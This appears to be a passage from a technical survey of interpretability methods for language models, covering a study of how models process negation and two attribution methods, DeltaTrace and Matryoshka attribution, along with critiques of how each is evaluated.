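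### Component scores in a study of negation

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that an instruction not to do something can backfire. It tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and a positive version with "indeed" instead of "not". The models preferred the right answer for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" still shifted the logits in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, so the models did process the negation, but often not strongly enough to change the answer.

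Zhou and colleagues used contrastive scores to find the components that favour the right answer. If y₋ is the right answer to the negated prompt ("dog") and y₊ is the right answer to the positive one ("frog"), the contribution of a component with output x on prompt P is

C(x, P) = LN(x) · (u(y₋) − u(y₊)),

where LN is the model's final normalisation and u gives a token's output weights. The contrastive score is C on the negated prompt minus C on the positive prompt. A component that adds 3 to the lead of "dog" over "frog" in the negated prompt and 1 in the positive prompt therefore scores 2. The score contrasts both the answers and the prompts, which removes a general preference for "dog".

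In Llama-3.1-8B, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in roughly layers 17 to 25 had the highest scores. MLPs are the parts of a transformer layer that process each position separately. Zhou and colleagues broke down the output of these MLPs with sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a combination of a few learned features. They inspected about 50 features by hand for each of 20 prompts and found interpretable ones for 8 prompts. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, for example, one feature promoted "Windows".

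Zhou and colleagues confirmed a different part of the account by disabling attention at the last position, letting it draw only on itself and the first token. Disabling it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so attention there helps to process "not". Disabling it from layer 17 onwards raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%, so some later attention promotes the wrong answer. They chose layer 17 based on accuracy on the same prompts, so the gain is somewhat larger than it would be on new ones.

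They also used the altered runs to select MLPs whose contributions depended on attention. But they did not disable the selected MLPs or features to see whether the answer changed. The contrastive scores measure only a component's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. The evidence for the role of attention is therefore causal, but the roles of individual components remain hypotheses.

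### DeltaTrace: signed scores that add up to a measured change

DeltaTrace, from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, contrasts two inputs instead of two output tokens. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the tokens to be explained replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. In both runs, it measures the log-probability of the same response y:

F(x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y), with ΔF = F(original) − F(masked).

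The method divides ΔF among the masked tokens. DeltaTrace replaces the single-point slope that backpropagation uses for each operation with the average slope between the two runs, so the scores add up to ΔF exactly. When both factors of a product change, it splits their joint effect equally between them. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 5, the product rises by 3.8. The value's share of this rise is its change times the average weight, 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, and the weight's share is its change times the average value, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

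In the three-input network, replacing all inputs with zeros lowers the logit of A from 3 to 1. The same procedure gives scores of 1.5, 1 and −0.5, which add up to the difference of 2. The negative score for x₃ still shows that this input is evidence against A.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace with Qwen3-8B on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. It had the smallest area under the deletion curve on 10 tasks and beat AttnLRP on 12. On MATH, the areas were 0.232 for DeltaTrace and 0.368 for AttnLRP. When the model had to follow chains of variable assignments, DeltaTrace's highest-ranked tokens included 88% of the relevant text and AttnLRP's included 79%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 42 of 48 examples and DeltaTrace in 41.

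The deletion test favors DeltaTrace because it uses the same end-of-sequence marker and measures the log-probability of the same response. It also provides little evidence about the negative scores. Removing evidence against a response should make the response more likely, but the evaluation replaces each point on the curve with the lowest value so far, so the curve can never rise. Masking only the tokens with negative scores would be a simple way to check them. As with conservation in LRP, the exact sum does not prove faithfulness.

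### Matryoshka attribution: one ranking for every level of sparsity

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) learns scores that rank a model's internal components, such as attention heads and MLPs, by how much the model needs them. Each training step draws a random number k, mostly keeps the k components with the highest scores, and replaces the activations of the others with those from a prompt that calls for a different answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The components kept for a small k are also kept for a larger k, so a single ranking works for every level of sparsity.

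The evaluation also covers many levels, which avoids the problem of comparing maps of different sizes. If L(k) is the logit of the original answer minus that of the other prompt's answer with k components kept, and n is the number of components, then

faithfulness(k) = (L(k) − L(0)) / (L(n) − L(0)).

The benchmark calculates the area under this curve from 0.1% to 100% of the components. On its secret test set, which covers 12 combinations of task and model, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the next-best entry scored 1.95. In Arora and colleagues' own tests on the public set, Matryoshka attribution did significantly better than all the baselines they tuned, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP.

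A selection that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so these numbers do not mean that the selected components reproduce the model almost three times as accurately. For example, if L is 2 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 6 for some selection, that selection's faithfulness is 2 because it favours the original answer far more than the model does. Leaving out components that oppose the answer can produce this effect, so a selection can score higher by hiding evidence against the output.

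Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and that large selections dominate it. A random ranking scores about 0.25, mostly because faithfulness rises to 1 as the selection approaches the full model. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which gives small selections more weight and counts only how often the original answer still wins.

The comparison with gradient methods is also somewhat biased, since Matryoshka attribution trains on the same kind of replacement that the benchmark uses. But the methods are closely related. Arora and colleagues prove that Matryoshka attribution's first training step amounts to a form of gradient times input, and that averaging this step over many values of k gives a form of Integrated Gradients. The advantage therefore comes from continuing to train after that step.

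Unlike DeltaTrace, the method learns only a ranking of components. Adding the same number to every score does not change the ranking, so the scores have no zero point to separate components that opposed the answer from those that had no effect.
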